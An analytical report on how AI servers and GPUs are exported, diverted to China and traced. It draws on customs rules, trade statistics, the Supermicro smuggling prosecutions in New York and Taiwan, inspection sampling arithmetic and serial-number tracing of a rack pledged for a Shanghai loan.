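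The January 2026 rule for China also requires an applicant to tell BIS how many units of the product it has shipped to customers in the United States, and to show that the total computing power exported to China and Macau will be no more than half of what American customers received. An independent American laboratory has to check every shipment before export, but it may test a representative sample from a batch, and its certificate confirms the product's performance, not the identity of each unit. The rule does not require a list of serial numbers. BIS says it will confirm applicants' statements "using any methods it deems appropriate", so it could ask for a list in a particular case.

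### Used cars and guns

American exporters already report identification numbers for some other goods. Anyone who exports a used car must enter its vehicle identification number (VIN) in the export filing, or a product number if it has no VIN. eCFR's *Export Control*, a customs regulation, also requires the owner to provide proof of ownership. If the car leaves by sea or air, customs officers must have the papers and the vehicle at least 72 hours before export.

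The regulation also penalizes tampering. A person who knowingly exports a vehicle with a removed or altered identification number can face a penalty of up to $10,000, and the government can seize the vehicle. The export filing rules have no equivalent provision for a server whose label someone has loosened with a hair dryer, though prosecutors can charge smuggling and false statements under other laws.

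The VIN requirement applies only to vehicles that have already had an owner. It is mainly used against theft, since police can compare the VIN with a list of stolen cars. A server serial number could work the same way if a manufacturer or BIS kept a list of missing servers. The number would identify the server but not the accelerators, much as a VIN does not show whether a car still has its original engine.

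Guns are a closer comparison, because BIS controls many of them. Exporters who send certain firearms abroad temporarily have to report the manufacturer, model, calibre and serial number in the export filing. BIS can also require these details as a condition of a licence. The filing system can therefore accept serial numbers for goods under BIS control, and a licence condition may be a quicker way to get them for AI servers than a new regulation. Entering eight hundred GPU serial numbers by hand would be a lot of work, but the exporter could submit them as a file if the system allowed it.

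### Why a chip's tariff code changes

Customs officers classify goods by their form on arrival at the border. The first six digits of a tariff code come from an international system, and countries add their own digits. The same accelerator can therefore be classified under different codes at different borders. The table shows the usual codes for the 800 GPUs in the example.

| What crosses the border | Usual tariff code | Quantity |
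|---|---|---|
| Packaged GPUs | 8542.31, processors and controllers | 800 |
| Loose modules or plug-in cards | 8473.30, computer parts, or 8471.80, other computer units | 800 |
| Baseboards with eight modules | 8473.30, computer parts | 100 |
| Finished servers | 8471.50, processing units | 100 |

The quantity drops from 800 to 100 although no chips have gone missing. A country that imports loaded baseboards and exports servers records "parts" coming in and "processing units" going out. Nobody can match the two flows from the totals, because both codes also cover ordinary computer hardware. An office server and an eight-GPU machine can both enter as 8471.50, and a box of 8473.30 might contain GPU baseboards or cheap plastic covers. For some goods the American schedule sets no unit of quantity, and the exporter enters an X instead.

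Unlike the tariff code, the export classification shows that a controlled chip is present, whether the chip is loose (3A090) or built into a server (4A090 or a ".z" entry). An American official can see both the export classification and the tariff code in one filing, but a Malaysian or Chinese customs officer normally works from the tariff code and the description.

### Does the January 2026 chip tariff help?

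On 14 January 2026 President Trump signed a proclamation that put a 25% duty on imports of certain advanced chips and products containing them. As issued, the proclamation defines the chips by ranges of TPP and memory bandwidth. One range, a TPP between 14,000 and 17,500 with a bandwidth between 4,500 and 5,000 gigabytes per second, fits the H200, and another fits AMD's MI325X. The duty also covers computer parts and processing units, so it can apply to a server because of the chips inside.

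An importer therefore has to find out whether the chips in a server fall within those ranges and choose the tariff code accordingly. This tells customs more than it normally learns about the inside of a computer, but the importer doesn't have to name the chips, say how many there are or give their serial numbers. The H100 falls outside the ranges because it has less memory bandwidth than the H200, though the same TPP, and the B200 falls outside because it is too powerful. A server on which no duty is due could contain H100s, B200s or no accelerators.

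The proclamation also exempts chips for American data centres and several other uses. It probably matters most for H200s bound for China, because the January export rule requires laboratory testing in the United States and most of these chips come from Asia. Such a chip could be subject to import duty and then need a performance certificate before export.

### The 100-server order on official forms

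Suppose the 100 servers contain H200s and the integrator builds them in the United States for a foreign buyer who needs a licence. An official with access to the forms could learn the following from them.

| Document | What it shows | Number of accelerators | Which accelerators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence application | Model, 100 servers, buyer, price, total TPP | 800, by division | Unknown |
| US export filing | 100 computers marked ".z", consignee, value | At least 100 | Unknown |
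| Import declaration abroad | 100 computers and their value | Unknown | Unknown |
| Published trade statistics | A small part of a national total | Unknown | Unknown |

From the export filing alone, the official knows that each server has at least one controlled chip. A server valued at several hundred thousand dollars probably holds more than one or two GPUs, although the price also depends on memory, networking and market conditions.

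Suppose that three H200 servers turn up in Shanghai. The official could look for exporters who had licences for that model and see who received the servers. The forms would not show whether these three came from this order or another one for the same model. To find out, the official would have to take the servers' serial numbers to the integrator. The forms also do not show whether the buyer still has the other 97. Seller audits and government visits can check that, as could the chips themselves if proposed location rules become law.

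If the integrator instead built the servers in Taiwan and shipped them to a country that needed no licence, there would be no American licence application or export filing for the finished servers. An official in Washington would have to ask foreign customs services or the companies involved about the shipment.

### Malaysia's airport seizures

False declarations are a simpler problem than missing fields. On 15 October 2026, customs officers inspected a shipment in the free trade zone of Kuala Lumpur's main airport and found 30 servers with advanced AI chips. The servers had been declared as "electric components", according to Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026), an Associated Press story. They were on their way from one Asian country to another, but customs did not name either country.

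Malaysia has required permits for the export, transit and transshipment of high-performance AI chips of American origin since 2025. Covering transit is important because goods that only pass through a free trade zone often escape the checks on a country's own exports. The servers in October had no permit. The customs department said the smugglers sent them through Malaysia to avoid restrictions on the next leg.

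The rule depends on someone recognising the chips. A server that arrives from another Asian country in a Taiwanese brand's case may have little on the outside to show it contains an American-designed accelerator. If the paperwork lists it as a component, a customs officer has no particular reason to ask for a permit. Its weight and value could give it away, since an eight-GPU server weighs more than 100 kilograms and costs as much as a house, but a smuggler can lie about the value.

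The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026) reports that officers seized 72 servers at the airport in June, declared as "computer components". That description is false for a finished server but close to correct for a GPU baseboard, so it would look normal among honest declarations. Customs linked the shipment to a syndicate behind an earlier case. Evertiq's *Malaysia seizes AI servers in suspected chip smuggling network* (2026) says officials have connected the syndicate to at least five cases, worth more than 100 million ringgit (about $24 million) in total.

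The two seizures also show that a count of servers is a poor measure of the hardware inside them. The 72 servers seized in June were worth 52.9 million ringgit, or about 735,000 each, while the 30 seized in October were worth 49.5 million, or 1.65 million each. Customs has not published the models, so the October servers may have had newer or more accelerators, or the valuation methods may have differed. An estimate of eight GPUs per server could be badly wrong for the June shipment.

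### A $3.2 billion gap in the trade figures

Seizures reveal only the shipments that officers happen to open. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Isabel Juniewicz of Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, tried to estimate the whole flow by comparing China's and Malaysia's figures for the same trade. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

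Economists call such pairs mirror statistics, and a large gap between them is a common sign of smuggling or tax evasion. A smuggler would have to hide the servers from Malaysian customs but would have less need to hide them from Chinese customs, since the export ban is American. The servers would then appear correctly in China's figures but as something else, or not at all, in Malaysia's. The October and June seizures fit this pattern because the servers passed through a free trade zone as "components".

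Inferring $3 billion of smuggled chips from a $3.2 billion gap requires assuming that most of the missing trade was in servers with controlled accelerators. The tariff codes cannot confirm this because they also cover ordinary servers, which companies can generally sell to China without breaking the chip rules.

Malaysia also makes a lot of servers. TrendForce (2025), a Taiwanese market research firm, reports that Wiwynn has assembled racks in Johor since 2023 and that Supermicro's new capacity there, which began shipping in late 2024, can produce up to 5,000 racks a month. China's customs service records imports by the country where the goods were made, while an exporting country normally records where it is sending them. If a company assembles an ordinary server in Johor and sells it to a distributor in Singapore or Hong Kong, who sends it on to China, China will record an import from Malaysia,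 and Malaysia will record an export to Singapore or Hong Kong. This produces the same gap without smuggling and is probably the strongest alternative explanation, though smugglers could use the same route.

Other differences matter less. Import figures usually include freight and insurance, which export figures leave out, but these typically add only a few per cent, and China's total is more than six times Malaysia's. Goods that leave one country in December and arrive in January are counted in different years, but this should have little effect over a two-year period.

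The value per server would be a better test. If the machines in China's figures cost about as much as those that Malaysia seized, they are very likely AI servers. $3.2 billion would buy about 8,000 servers at the October value of roughly $400,000 each, or nearly 18,000 at the June value of about $180,000. Ordinary servers cost far less, so the same sum would buy many more of them, and the quantities in China's import records should show the difference.

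Records of individual shipments give firmer evidence on a smaller scale. C4ADS (2026), a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit networks, identified 50 export shipments of restricted Nvidia GPUs that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. They were worth about $13.4 million in total, less than half of one per cent of the $3.2 billion gap in the Malaysian figures. Juniewicz's "consistent with" fairly describes that gap. Some of it was very probably smuggled AI servers, given the seizures and court cases, but national totals cannot show how much.

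## Checking a shipment by its server serial numbers

Sellers and governments mainly use server serial numbers to check whether a particular buyer still has the servers it ordered, which national trade totals cannot show. The process starts before the sale and may end months later with a visit to a warehouse.

### The usual steps

The seller first asks the buyer for an end-user statement. In it, the buyer names the company that will run the servers and where it will run them, and promises not to pass them on to anyone the export rules exclude. The seller can see only that somebody signed the statement, and has to guess whether the buyer will keep the promise.

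Some sellers also keep a list of approved buyers. Supermicro's Taiwanese subsidiary sells servers with Nvidia's B300 GPUs only to companies on such a list, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nine indicted by Taiwan over illegal export of Nvidia B300 GPUs*. Screening can stop a sale, as Nvidia says it did in the second American case over Supermicro servers. But staff judge the company mostly from documents, before there is a shipment to inspect.

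When the servers leave the factory, the seller records their serial numbers and the delivery address. The carrier later confirms delivery, which shows where the boxes were on that day only.

The seller may then audit the buyer, at least after a large order. An employee or hired auditor visits the site and compares the serial numbers on the machines with those in the shipment record. A government can make the same comparison in a post-shipment verification, a visit to check that exported goods are where the exporter said they would be. In the United States, the Commerce Department does this. Lying to its officers is a crime, which gives them an advantage over a seller's auditors, but they usually look at the same cases and labels.

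| Step | What the checker observes | What the checker infers |
|---|---|---|
| End-user statement | A signed promise | The buyer will run the servers at the stated site |
| Approved-buyer list | Documents about a company | The company is a genuine user |
| Shipment record | Server serial numbers and a delivery | The servers are still at that address |
| Seller's audit | Cases, boxes and labels | These are the machines the seller shipped, with their GPUs inside |
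| Government visit | Cases, boxes and labels, plus the buyer's answers | The same, and that nobody has broken export law |

A thorough auditor could go further, for example by asking to see the servers running. Nothing in a label check requires it.

### $2.5 billion of servers for one customer

In the New York case, prosecutors describe deception at almost all of these steps. The U.S. Department of Justice published their account in March 2026, and its claims are allegations except where a defendant has since admitted guilt.

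Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw co-founded Supermicro, sat on its board and was its senior vice president for business development. Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang was a general manager in its Taiwan office. Prosecutors say the two men worked with brokers who had customers in China, and directed executives at a Southeast Asian company to order Supermicro servers as if for that company's own use. The company, which prosecutors call Company-1, bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers between 2024 and 2025. The third defendant, Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, was a broker whom prosecutors describe as a "fixer".

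Supermicro's staff had to approve the orders, so the defendants and Company-1's executives allegedly prepared false documents naming Company-1 as the end user. As the orders grew, Supermicro's compliance team put shipments on hold and started audits, according to Nonpro Archive. Prosecutors say Liaw and Chang took steps to remove the holds. Chang also allegedly helped produce false leases suggesting that Company-1 had enough data-centre space for everything it was buying.

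Prosecutors say that servers worth at least $510 million went to China between late April and mid-May 2025 alone, but they don't say how many. The servers that Malaysian customs seized in October 2026 were valued at about $400,000 each. At that price, $510 million would buy about 1,275 servers, with roughly 10,000 GPUs if each held eight, and the whole $2.5 billion would buy about 6,250 servers. The real prices could be quite different, but these figures give an idea of how much hardware an auditor would have expected to find.

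The defendants allegedly staged thousands of non-working replicas for Supermicro's compliance staff at the places where Company-1 claimed to store its purchases. Some stood in a rented warehouse for an audit in August 2025, about three months after the spring shipments, so even a perfect audit would have come too late to stop those shipments.

One auditor allegedly did not see the replicas in person. According to a CNN story carried by KEYT, a California television station, Sun allegedly gave photos and videos of the staged servers to a compliance auditor who was "off-site enjoying entertainment" at the buyer's expense. According to Nonpro Archive's summary of the indictment, Chang also arranged for a "friendly" auditor and managed access to the sites with Company-1's executives.

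Some of the same replicas allegedly reappeared at the Commerce Department's visit in December 2025, after Sun and another broker relabelled them. According to the indictment, as reported in AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026), Sun also made false statements to the Commerce officer during the inspection. Surveillance cameras filmed the preparations. The Justice Department calls this an attempt to pass the inspection but does not say what the officer concluded at the time.

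### Sun's guilty plea and Liaw's denial

Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to four counts of conspiracy: to violate export controls, to smuggle goods out of the United States, to defraud the country and to obstruct justice. The March charges did not include the obstruction count. It may well concern the inspection, but AsiaOne's details of the inspection come from the indictment rather than from what Sun said in court.

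The plea therefore establishes that Sun joined one conspiracy to divert servers and another to obstruct justice. It does not confirm every detail of the prosecutors' account, such as the number of replicas, or prove the case against anyone else.

Constantin (2026) reports in *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* that Sun made a deal with prosecutors and that a judge will sentence him in September 2027. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and has left Supermicro's board. Chang had not appeared in court as of October. Supermicro said in August that its current senior leaders had not known about the scheme.

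On 8 December, prosecutors unsealed a superseding indictment, which replaces the earlier one. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged in Superseding Indictment with Conspiring to Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) names Shuwei "Sam" Shao as a new defendant alongside Liaw and Chang. PBS News' *Chinese CEO working on behalf of Megaspeed diverted Nvidia AI chips* (2026) describes Shao as a Chinese electronics executive who worked on behalf of Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore. The alleged conspiracy again includes replicas meant to pass US inspections, according to AFP's *US indicts Megaspeed intermediary in Chinese Nvidia chip scam*. Shao is presumed innocent, like the others.

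### What the inspectors could not see

If the stickers in the warehouse carried numbers from Supermicro's shipment record, an inspector who compared the two would have found a match every time. But the inspector would have been checking only the stickers. An inspector can't tell from a closed case whether it contains GPUs, whether it would start, or how long its label has been there. An inspector who visits in December also can't see where a server was in May.

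Switching on a few machines would have answered the most important question, whether they were real, because the replicas did not work. A real server can also report its GPUs' serial numbers electronically. However, a warehouse may lack the power and cooling to run an eight-GPU server. If inspectors accept that servers are switched off because they are in storage, they give up the easiest way to tell a real machine from a fake.

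Storage is also a warning sign, because AI servers lose value as newer models come out and most buyers want them running within weeks. If any of the replicas in December stood in for servers bought in the spring, Company-1 was asking the inspector to believe that it had left very expensive machines unused for about seven months. An experienced officer would surely doubt this, but a serial number check has no place to record that doubt.

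The allegations about the auditor suggest a different weakness. The seller needed to know whether its customer and its own managers were telling the truth, and an auditor who relied on them for access and photographs could not find out. Photographs of labels can be useful when the seller trusts the person taking them. The compliance team's holds, which it placed after noticing that one buyer's orders were growing fast, look more effective than the audits that followed. If the prosecutors are right, the holds failed because senior people intervened.

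### 130 servers in Taiwan

Prosecutors in Keelung, a port city in northern Taiwan, announced their own case over Supermicro servers on 24 August 2026. According to Taipei Times (2026), eight people face charges of breach of trust and document forgery over the exports to China, and a ninth faces charges in a related case about money allegedly siphoned from a distributor. Most reports count all nine, while Focus Taiwan's *8 indicted over illegal Nvidia server exports to China* (2026) counts eight. The eight include an employee of Nvidia's Taiwan unit and two from Supermicro's.

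The sales procedure looked strict. Besides being on the approved list, a buyer had to sign an agreement not to re-export the servers or sell them to customers under sanctions. According to a Keelung prosecutors' office document cited in Associated Press' *Taiwan charges 9 over AI server exports to China* (2026), company staff must also check the client on site if it buys more than eight high-end AI servers. Tom's Hardware, relying on DIGITIMES, puts the threshold at eight or more and says representatives of both Nvidia and Supermicro lead the inspection.

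Flying Tiger Tech, a Taiwanese server trader, reportedly got onto the approved list and then ordered 130 servers, which would contain 1,040 GPUs if each held eight. It declared that it was the end user and would install the servers in Taiwan. Albatron Technology, a distributor for Supermicro, placed the order on its behalf. According to Tom's Hardware, ordering through a distributor also limited how closely Supermicro checked the buyer.

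Of the 74 servers that reached China, 50 went through Indonesia and 16 went directly. The other eight went to Japan, where some of the defendants had set up a company, and then through Hong Kong. Prosecutors say an attempt to export the remaining 56 servers failed. They also accuse some defendants of creating fake websites and false information.

The Next Web's *Nine charged in Taiwan over 130 Nvidia B300 servers bound for China* calls the alleged method "documentary rather than technical". The main accusation is that the group produced false paperwork stating that the servers would stay in Taiwan. This is a simpler fraud than the one in New York. A serial number check after delivery should have a good chance of exposing it, because an inspector could not read the labels of missing servers.

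A lower threshold would not have helped, since 130 servers is about 16 times the number that triggers a visit. The more serious problem is who carried out the procedure. Prosecutors said in a statement quoted in Taipei Times that the defendants were "fully aware" of the "rigorous internal control procedures" at Nvidia and Supermicro and colluded with one another. If employees of both companies were involved, having both companies at an inspection was a weaker safeguard than it appears.

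An honest inspector could have checked whether the building had enough power for the servers. An eight-GPU B300 server draws about 14 kilowatts at full load, so 130 of them need about 1.8 megawatts before cooling. A trading company's office or an ordinary warehouse is unlikely to have that much. Inspectors can look at the electrical supply themselves, whereas the leases in the New York case were only documents. An unsuitable building is a good reason to refuse the order, although servers could still be moved out of a suitable one.

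Supermicro has tried to show that its controls eventually worked. In its July *Taiwan Business Update* (2026), the company said that the authorities had confirmed it was not a target and that it had been helping them for several months. After the charges, it credited this cooperation for the arrests of its two former employees. Nvidia said it would work with the Taiwanese authorities to resolve the allegations. It was also reportedly making its server checks stricter (Chen, 2026, *Supermicro smuggling probes reportedly push Nvidia to tighten AI server checks further*). Having someone outside the sales chain carry out the visits would probably help more than stricter checks of the same documents.

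### The arithmetic of sampling

An inspector who cannot check every server has to check a sample. The chance of discovering a fraud then depends on the share of servers that are missing or fake (f), the probability that checking one of those servers reveals the problem (p), and the number of servers checked (n).

A server picked at random is missing or fake with probability f, and the check then reveals this with probability p. One check therefore succeeds with probability fp and finds nothing with probability 1 − fp. If the checks are independent, all n of them find nothing with probability (1 − fp)^n. The probability that at least one succeeds is

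P = 1 − (1 − fp)^n

Suppose half the servers are fake and the inspector checks five. If the check detects every fake, P is 1 − 0.5^5, or about 0.97. If it detects one fake in ten, P is 1 − 0.95^5, or about 0.23. If it cannot distinguish a fake server from a real one, P is zero. The table gives other cases.

| Share missing or fake (f) | Chance that a check reveals it (p) | P with 5 checks | P with 20 checks | Checks needed for P of at least 0.95 |
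|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.97 | Over 0.99 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.23 | 0.64 | 59 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.41 | 0.88 | 29 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 299 |
| Any | 0 | 0 | 0 | No number is enough |

The formula is approximate because it allows the same server to be picked twice, which an inspector would not normally do. For five perfect checks in an order of 100 servers, half of them fake, the exact probability of finding at least one fake is 0.972, while the formula gives 0.969. The difference grows as the inspector checks a larger share of the order, and perfect checks of every server are certain to find any fake.

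Label checks are very good at detecting missing servers. If an honest inspector visited the Taiwanese buyer after 74 of the 130 servers had left, picked five serial numbers at random from Supermicro's shipment record, and asked to see those machines, the chance that at least one was missing would be about 0.99. This works only if the numbers come from the seller's record. An inspector who instead picks five of the 56 servers still in the room will find five genuine labels on five genuine machines. The buyer also should not choose the sample or learn the numbers in advance.

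For replicas with convincing labels, p can be close to zero, and reading more labels barely helps the inspector. The table is probably too optimistic about weak checks because it treats them as independent, while replicas from the same workshop are likely to have the same flaws. If there is a 10% chance that an inspector knows what to look for, and otherwise every replica looks fine, then five checks of a half-fake order succeed about 10% of the time, not the 23% expected from independent checks, and twenty checks do no better.

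Most or all of the machines on display in the New York warehouse may have been replicas. If all of them were (f = 1), checking one server would be enough with a method that always detects a fake, while a method that never does (p = 0) would fail even on thousands of servers. An inspector with one afternoon would do better to run a few machines than to read another thousand labels.

### Trackers in server shipments

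A tracking device can report what happens between visits. In August 2025 Reuters reported that American authorities had secretly put trackers in AI server shipments they thought were at high risk of diversion, according to SiliconANGLE's *US government placing trackers in AI server shipments* (2025). Anonymous sources mentioned servers from Dell and Supermicro and chips from Nvidia and AMD. BIS, the FBI and Homeland Security Investigations were thought to be involved, and the aim was to build cases against smugglers.

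Officials had not confirmed the report at the time. Dell said it was not aware of such a government initiative, Supermicro would not discuss its security practices, and AMD did not comment. Nvidia said "we don't install secret tracking devices in our products", which does not contradict a report that the government installed them. The report is plausible because American authorities have used similar trackers against illegal exports of aircraft parts.

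The sources said the trackers were often in the packaging, and in one instance inside the servers. A tracker in the packaging stops following the servers if someone moves them to other boxes. This allegedly happened in the New York case before the servers went to China, so a tracker in the original packaging could have stayed in Southeast Asia and wrongly indicated that the servers were still there. A tracker inside a server follows it until the battery runs out or someone finds the tracker. Neither placement tracks the GPUs if someone takes them out of the server.

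Smugglers had reportedly begun to check Dell and Supermicro shipments routinely for trackers and had removed some, the largest of which were about the size of a smartphone. Smaller devices would be harder to find, but a smuggler with days to search a server has an advantage over an official who has to hide a device in it quickly.

The sampling formula also shows why a small number of trackers can be useful. Suppose that officials put trackers in 5% of shipments and smugglers find half of them before they report. A single diverted shipment then has only a 2.5% chance of being exposed by a tracker. If a network diverts 50 shipments, the chance that at least one tracker reports from the wrong country is about 72%, and one report may be enough to start an investigation into the rest. These numbers are invented, and the chance would be lower if the network searched every server carefully. Even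 so, trackers seem better suited to exposing a large, repeated operation than to finding one stolen server.

### The case for label checks

If a bar-code scan takes a minute, one person can check the labels on the 100-server order from the earlier example in less than two hours. The servers can be switched off and in their boxes, provided the number is on the box or the inspector may open it. The inspector needs no software, password or help from Nvidia. Uncovering the 800 modules inside would risk damaging the hardware, which few honest buyers would accept for a routine visit.

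Checking server serial numbers also catches careless diversion. A reseller that has sold half its servers and has not prepared for an inspection will fail a check of five sampled servers almost every time. Many smaller cases are probably closer to this than to a warehouse full of replicas, although the cases that reach court may not be typical. Serial numbers can also help trace servers after a diversion. Gigabyte used them to match the machines in Shanghai to its Malaysian customer.

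Even a check that smugglers can defeat makes them do things they would otherwise avoid. According to the New York prosecutors, the defendants needed replicas, warehouse space, false leases and help from several more people. Cameras filmed the preparations, and the visit by a federal officer gave the defendants an opportunity to commit another crime. It is unclear how much this contributed to the investigation.

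The cost of such preparations is unlikely to deter a large smuggler. If each replica cost $1,000, which is only a guess, 6,250 of them would cost about $6 million, or 0.25% of the $2.5 billion that Company-1 spent on servers. A warehouse and convincing replicas would be a much greater burden for someone diverting ten machines.

The labels therefore work best as a first test, which an inspector can apply to every server before choosing a few to examine more closely. If half the machines were replicas, turning on five at random would expose the fraud about 97% of the time, and would require only a power supply and a few hours' work. The inspector could also record the GPU serial numbers from those five while they were running. Without an earlier list to compare them with, though, the inspector could confirm only that the servers contained working GPUs, not that these were the ones the seller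 had shipped.

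## Tracing a server found in China back to its sale

In November 2026 journalists used the serial number of a server listed in a Chinese loan document to find out who had built it. The builder then matched the number to a sale in Malaysia. An audit works in the opposite direction, starting with the seller's list and looking for the machines on it.

### A rack pledged for a $14 million loan

The machine was a GB300 NVL72, a rack with 72 of Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs, which nobody may ship to China without an American licence. *Nvidia Blackwell chips pledged for $14M loan at Huang-linked site* (Stan, 2026) summarises the Bloomberg report of 27 November that made the case public. A company called Shanghai Shuoyao had borrowed 96 million yuan, about $14 million, from Shanghai Innovation Bank and pledged the rack as security. Bloomberg's reporters found the rack's serial number in documents submitted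 to Chinese regulators in November and entered it in a public warranty database, which showed that Gigabyte was the manufacturer.

Gigabyte at first declined to say who had bought the rack, citing company policy. Two days later it told the Taiwan stock exchange that the number belonged to a sample machine shipped to a Malaysian customer in late 2025 with an export permit. By 30 November it was comparing its internal records with customs documents and had asked the customer for proof of where the rack had gone, according to 黃 (2026), *自家AI伺服器遭爆流入中國、盤中挫逾半根停板！ 技嘉急澄清：合法出口馬來西亞*. Gigabyte said it could not yet confirm that the rack was in Shanghai. An AFP story in Deccan Chronicle, *Taiwan's Gigabyte Probes Reports About Nvidia Server Found in China* (2026), also describes the company as still investigating whether the rack in China was the one it had shipped. Gigabyte had therefore matched the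 number in a filing to its sales records, but nobody from the company had examined the machine.

The permit could lead to a second set of records. DIGITIMES's *GB300現身上海爆牽涉其中 技嘉喊冤「我們也是受害者」* (2026) describes it as American. If so, the US Commerce Department should have an application naming the purchaser and end user, and could identify the customer without asking Gigabyte. But Voltgrid News' *Gigabyte Calls Shanghai GB300 NVL72 Rack a Licensed 2025 Malaysia Sample* (2026) points out that Gigabyte has not published the permit, so outsiders cannot check what it allowed.

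The loan is oddly large. The servers that Malaysian customs seized in October were worth about $400,000 each, or $50,000 per GPU if each held eight. At that price, 72 GPUs would be worth $3.6 million, about a quarter of the loan. Either such racks are far more expensive in China, or the bank had other security as well.

### Did the number belong to the rack or the chips?

News reports differ on what the serial number identified. According to the Reuters story carried by AsiaOne, Bloomberg identified the Blackwell chips "from their serial numbers in Chinese documents". TechSpot's *Gigabyte says server with banned Nvidia chips found in Shanghai was shipped* (2026) repeats this. If this were literally true, the documents would contain GPU serial numbers, and investigators could trace individual chips.

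The number almost certainly belonged to the rack. Stan's account of the Bloomberg report refers to "the rack's serial number" and to a single database search. DIGITIMES, reporting on Gigabyte's press conference, also uses the Chinese term for a rack serial number. Reuters says Gigabyte traced the serial numbers "of AI servers". Gigabyte assigns serial numbers to the racks it builds, while Nvidia assigns them to the GPUs, so a search that leads to Gigabyte as the manufacturer fits a rack number much better than a GPU number.

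A rack contains many trays that can each have a serial number, so the reports that mention several serial numbers do not show that the documents listed GPUs. Bloomberg most likely identified the rack from its serial number and inferred the chips from the model, which would explain the confusing sentence.

### What the serial number established

| Question | Answer | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Who built the rack? | Gigabyte | Warranty database and Gigabyte's own statement |
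| What model is it? | GB300 NVL72, which normally has 72 GPUs | Loan documents |
| Who bought it first? | An unnamed Malaysian customer, in late 2025 | Gigabyte's sales records |
| Is it in Shanghai? | Probably | Loan documents only |
| What route did it take? | Unknown | None published |
| Who diverted it? | Unknown | None published |
| Are the original GPUs still inside? | Unknown, but likely | None published |

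The loan documents are good evidence of the rack's location because a bank has a strong reason to know where its collateral is. But a dishonest borrower can pledge equipment it does not have, and anyone can copy a serial number from a real machine into a form. A photograph of the rack in the data centre, or a visit by the bank, would be stronger evidence.

The rack left Gigabyte in late 2025 and was listed in a Shanghai loan filing by November 2026, so someone moved it to China within about a year. The Malaysian customer may have sent it there itself, or a later owner may have done so after a resale. Gigabyte says only that the equipment should not have ended up in Shanghai.

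The data centre has connections to Alice Huang, who founded Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company in the December indictment, but this is weak evidence about the route. Voltgrid News reports that Bloomberg has found no evidence that Megaspeed supplied the data centre with Nvidia hardware. According to AsiaOne, shipping records show that Megaspeed's Indonesian subsidiary bought Nvidia hardware from suppliers that included a Gigabyte unit, but those imports went to Indonesia, while the rack went to Malaysia. Gigabyte declined to say whether Megaspeed was a customer. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says Huang left in August 2025.

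The rack probably still holds its original 72 GPUs, because it was less than a year old, works as a single computer and is worth more intact. To confirm this, someone would have to read the GPUs' serial numbers from the running machine and compare them with Gigabyte's as-built list, which the owner has little reason to allow.

### From one rack to nearly 400 servers

Lenders register equipment so that a borrower cannot easily pledge the same machine twice. China's central bank keeps a registry for this, and Reuters had examined dozens of filings in it before Bloomberg published its report. The Korea Times' *Alice Huang-linked firms listed $270 mil. in AI servers in China* (2026), a Reuters story from 25 November, reported up to 764 servers and "modules" valued at $270 million. Reuters said the records did not establish that the machines contained banned chips, or show how and when they entered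 China.

One entry described 128 servers with eight GPUs each, 1,024 in total, and computing power of "989 PFLOPs". A petaflop is a thousand trillion operations per second. If 989 petaflops is the total for all the servers, each GPU performs about 966 trillion operations per second. If someone wrote the wrong unit and meant the speed of one GPU, the figure is 989 trillion, which is what an H100 or H200 can do with 16-bit numbers. Both readings suggest chips of that generation, but they also fit the H800, which has the same 16-bit speed and which Nvidia could sell in China until the United States tightened its rules in late 2023. The description therefore cannot show whether the servers were banned.

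A week after the Reuters story, a more specific New York Times report, carried in The Straits Times as *Restricted Nvidia chips found at firms in China linked to Alice Huang* (2026), identified nearly 400 servers with restricted chips at companies in Inner Mongolia, Shanghai and Anhui. Most had H100s or H200s, and 28 had Blackwell chips. The filings never mentioned Nvidia but listed the servers' serial numbers, which the reporters checked against records on the Supermicro and Gigabyte websites to find out which processors the servers contained.

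The two news organisations reviewed overlapping groups of companies, though not necessarily the same filings. The serial numbers allowed the New York Times to identify the chips in machines that the borrowers had described only in general terms, but did not show when each server had entered China. The date matters for the H200s because the US government decided in December 2025 to allow sales of that chip to China. Many of the filings were made before that decision, so the servers they described were apparently already in China by then.

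A "module" in these filings probably contains several accelerators rather than one. In April 2026 one company pledged 252 "AI computing modules" for a loan of $70 million, or about $278,000 per module. That is several times the price of one GPU but plausible for an eight-GPU server or a loaded baseboard. Counting each module as one chip would probably underestimate the number of GPUs by a factor of eight.

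### Warranty databases as evidence

Server makers keep warranty databases that list each server's model and warranty status by serial number, so they can help customers who report faults. Some makers let anyone search their database online. These records are useful to investigators because the maker created them at the time of sale, for its own business reasons, before anyone had a motive to hide where the server had gone.

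A database search usually reveals less than the company knows. Bloomberg could identify the manufacturer from the database, but only Gigabyte could provide the destination and date of the sale. The number of GPUs may also be unclear, as it was for the Hewlett Packard Enterprise customer whose parts list could be read as showing one, three or five. The database describes the server as it was when the factory sold it, so later changes may not appear.

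The database also does not show that the maker sold the server to the company that has it. Supermicro told the New York Times that it did not do business with the companies in question. Its statement is consistent with the findings, because the servers could have come through distributors.

Makers could use these databases more themselves. A warranty claim from China for a server sold to Malaysia would be a reason to investigate. A search for its serial number from a Chinese internet address would be another, although the searcher could easily be a journalist or a bank checking its collateral. An owner of diverted servers would probably avoid making warranty claims, and would then have to find parts and repairs elsewhere.

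### What Reuters could trace in 2024

In April 2024, well before the loan filings became public, Reuters reported that Chinese organisations had obtained restricted Nvidia chips inside servers made by Supermicro, Dell and Gigabyte. The organisations had bought them through local resellers after the United States tightened its controls in November 2023, according to AsiaOne.

Reuters could identify the buyers, the makers of the servers and the type of seller, but it could not establish whether the resellers had acquired the equipment before the rules changed. Equipment acquired earlier might have entered China legally, while later imports would have suggested that someone had broken the new rules. Gigabyte said at the time that it complied with Taiwanese law and international regulations, but nobody could check that claim without knowing when it had sold the servers.

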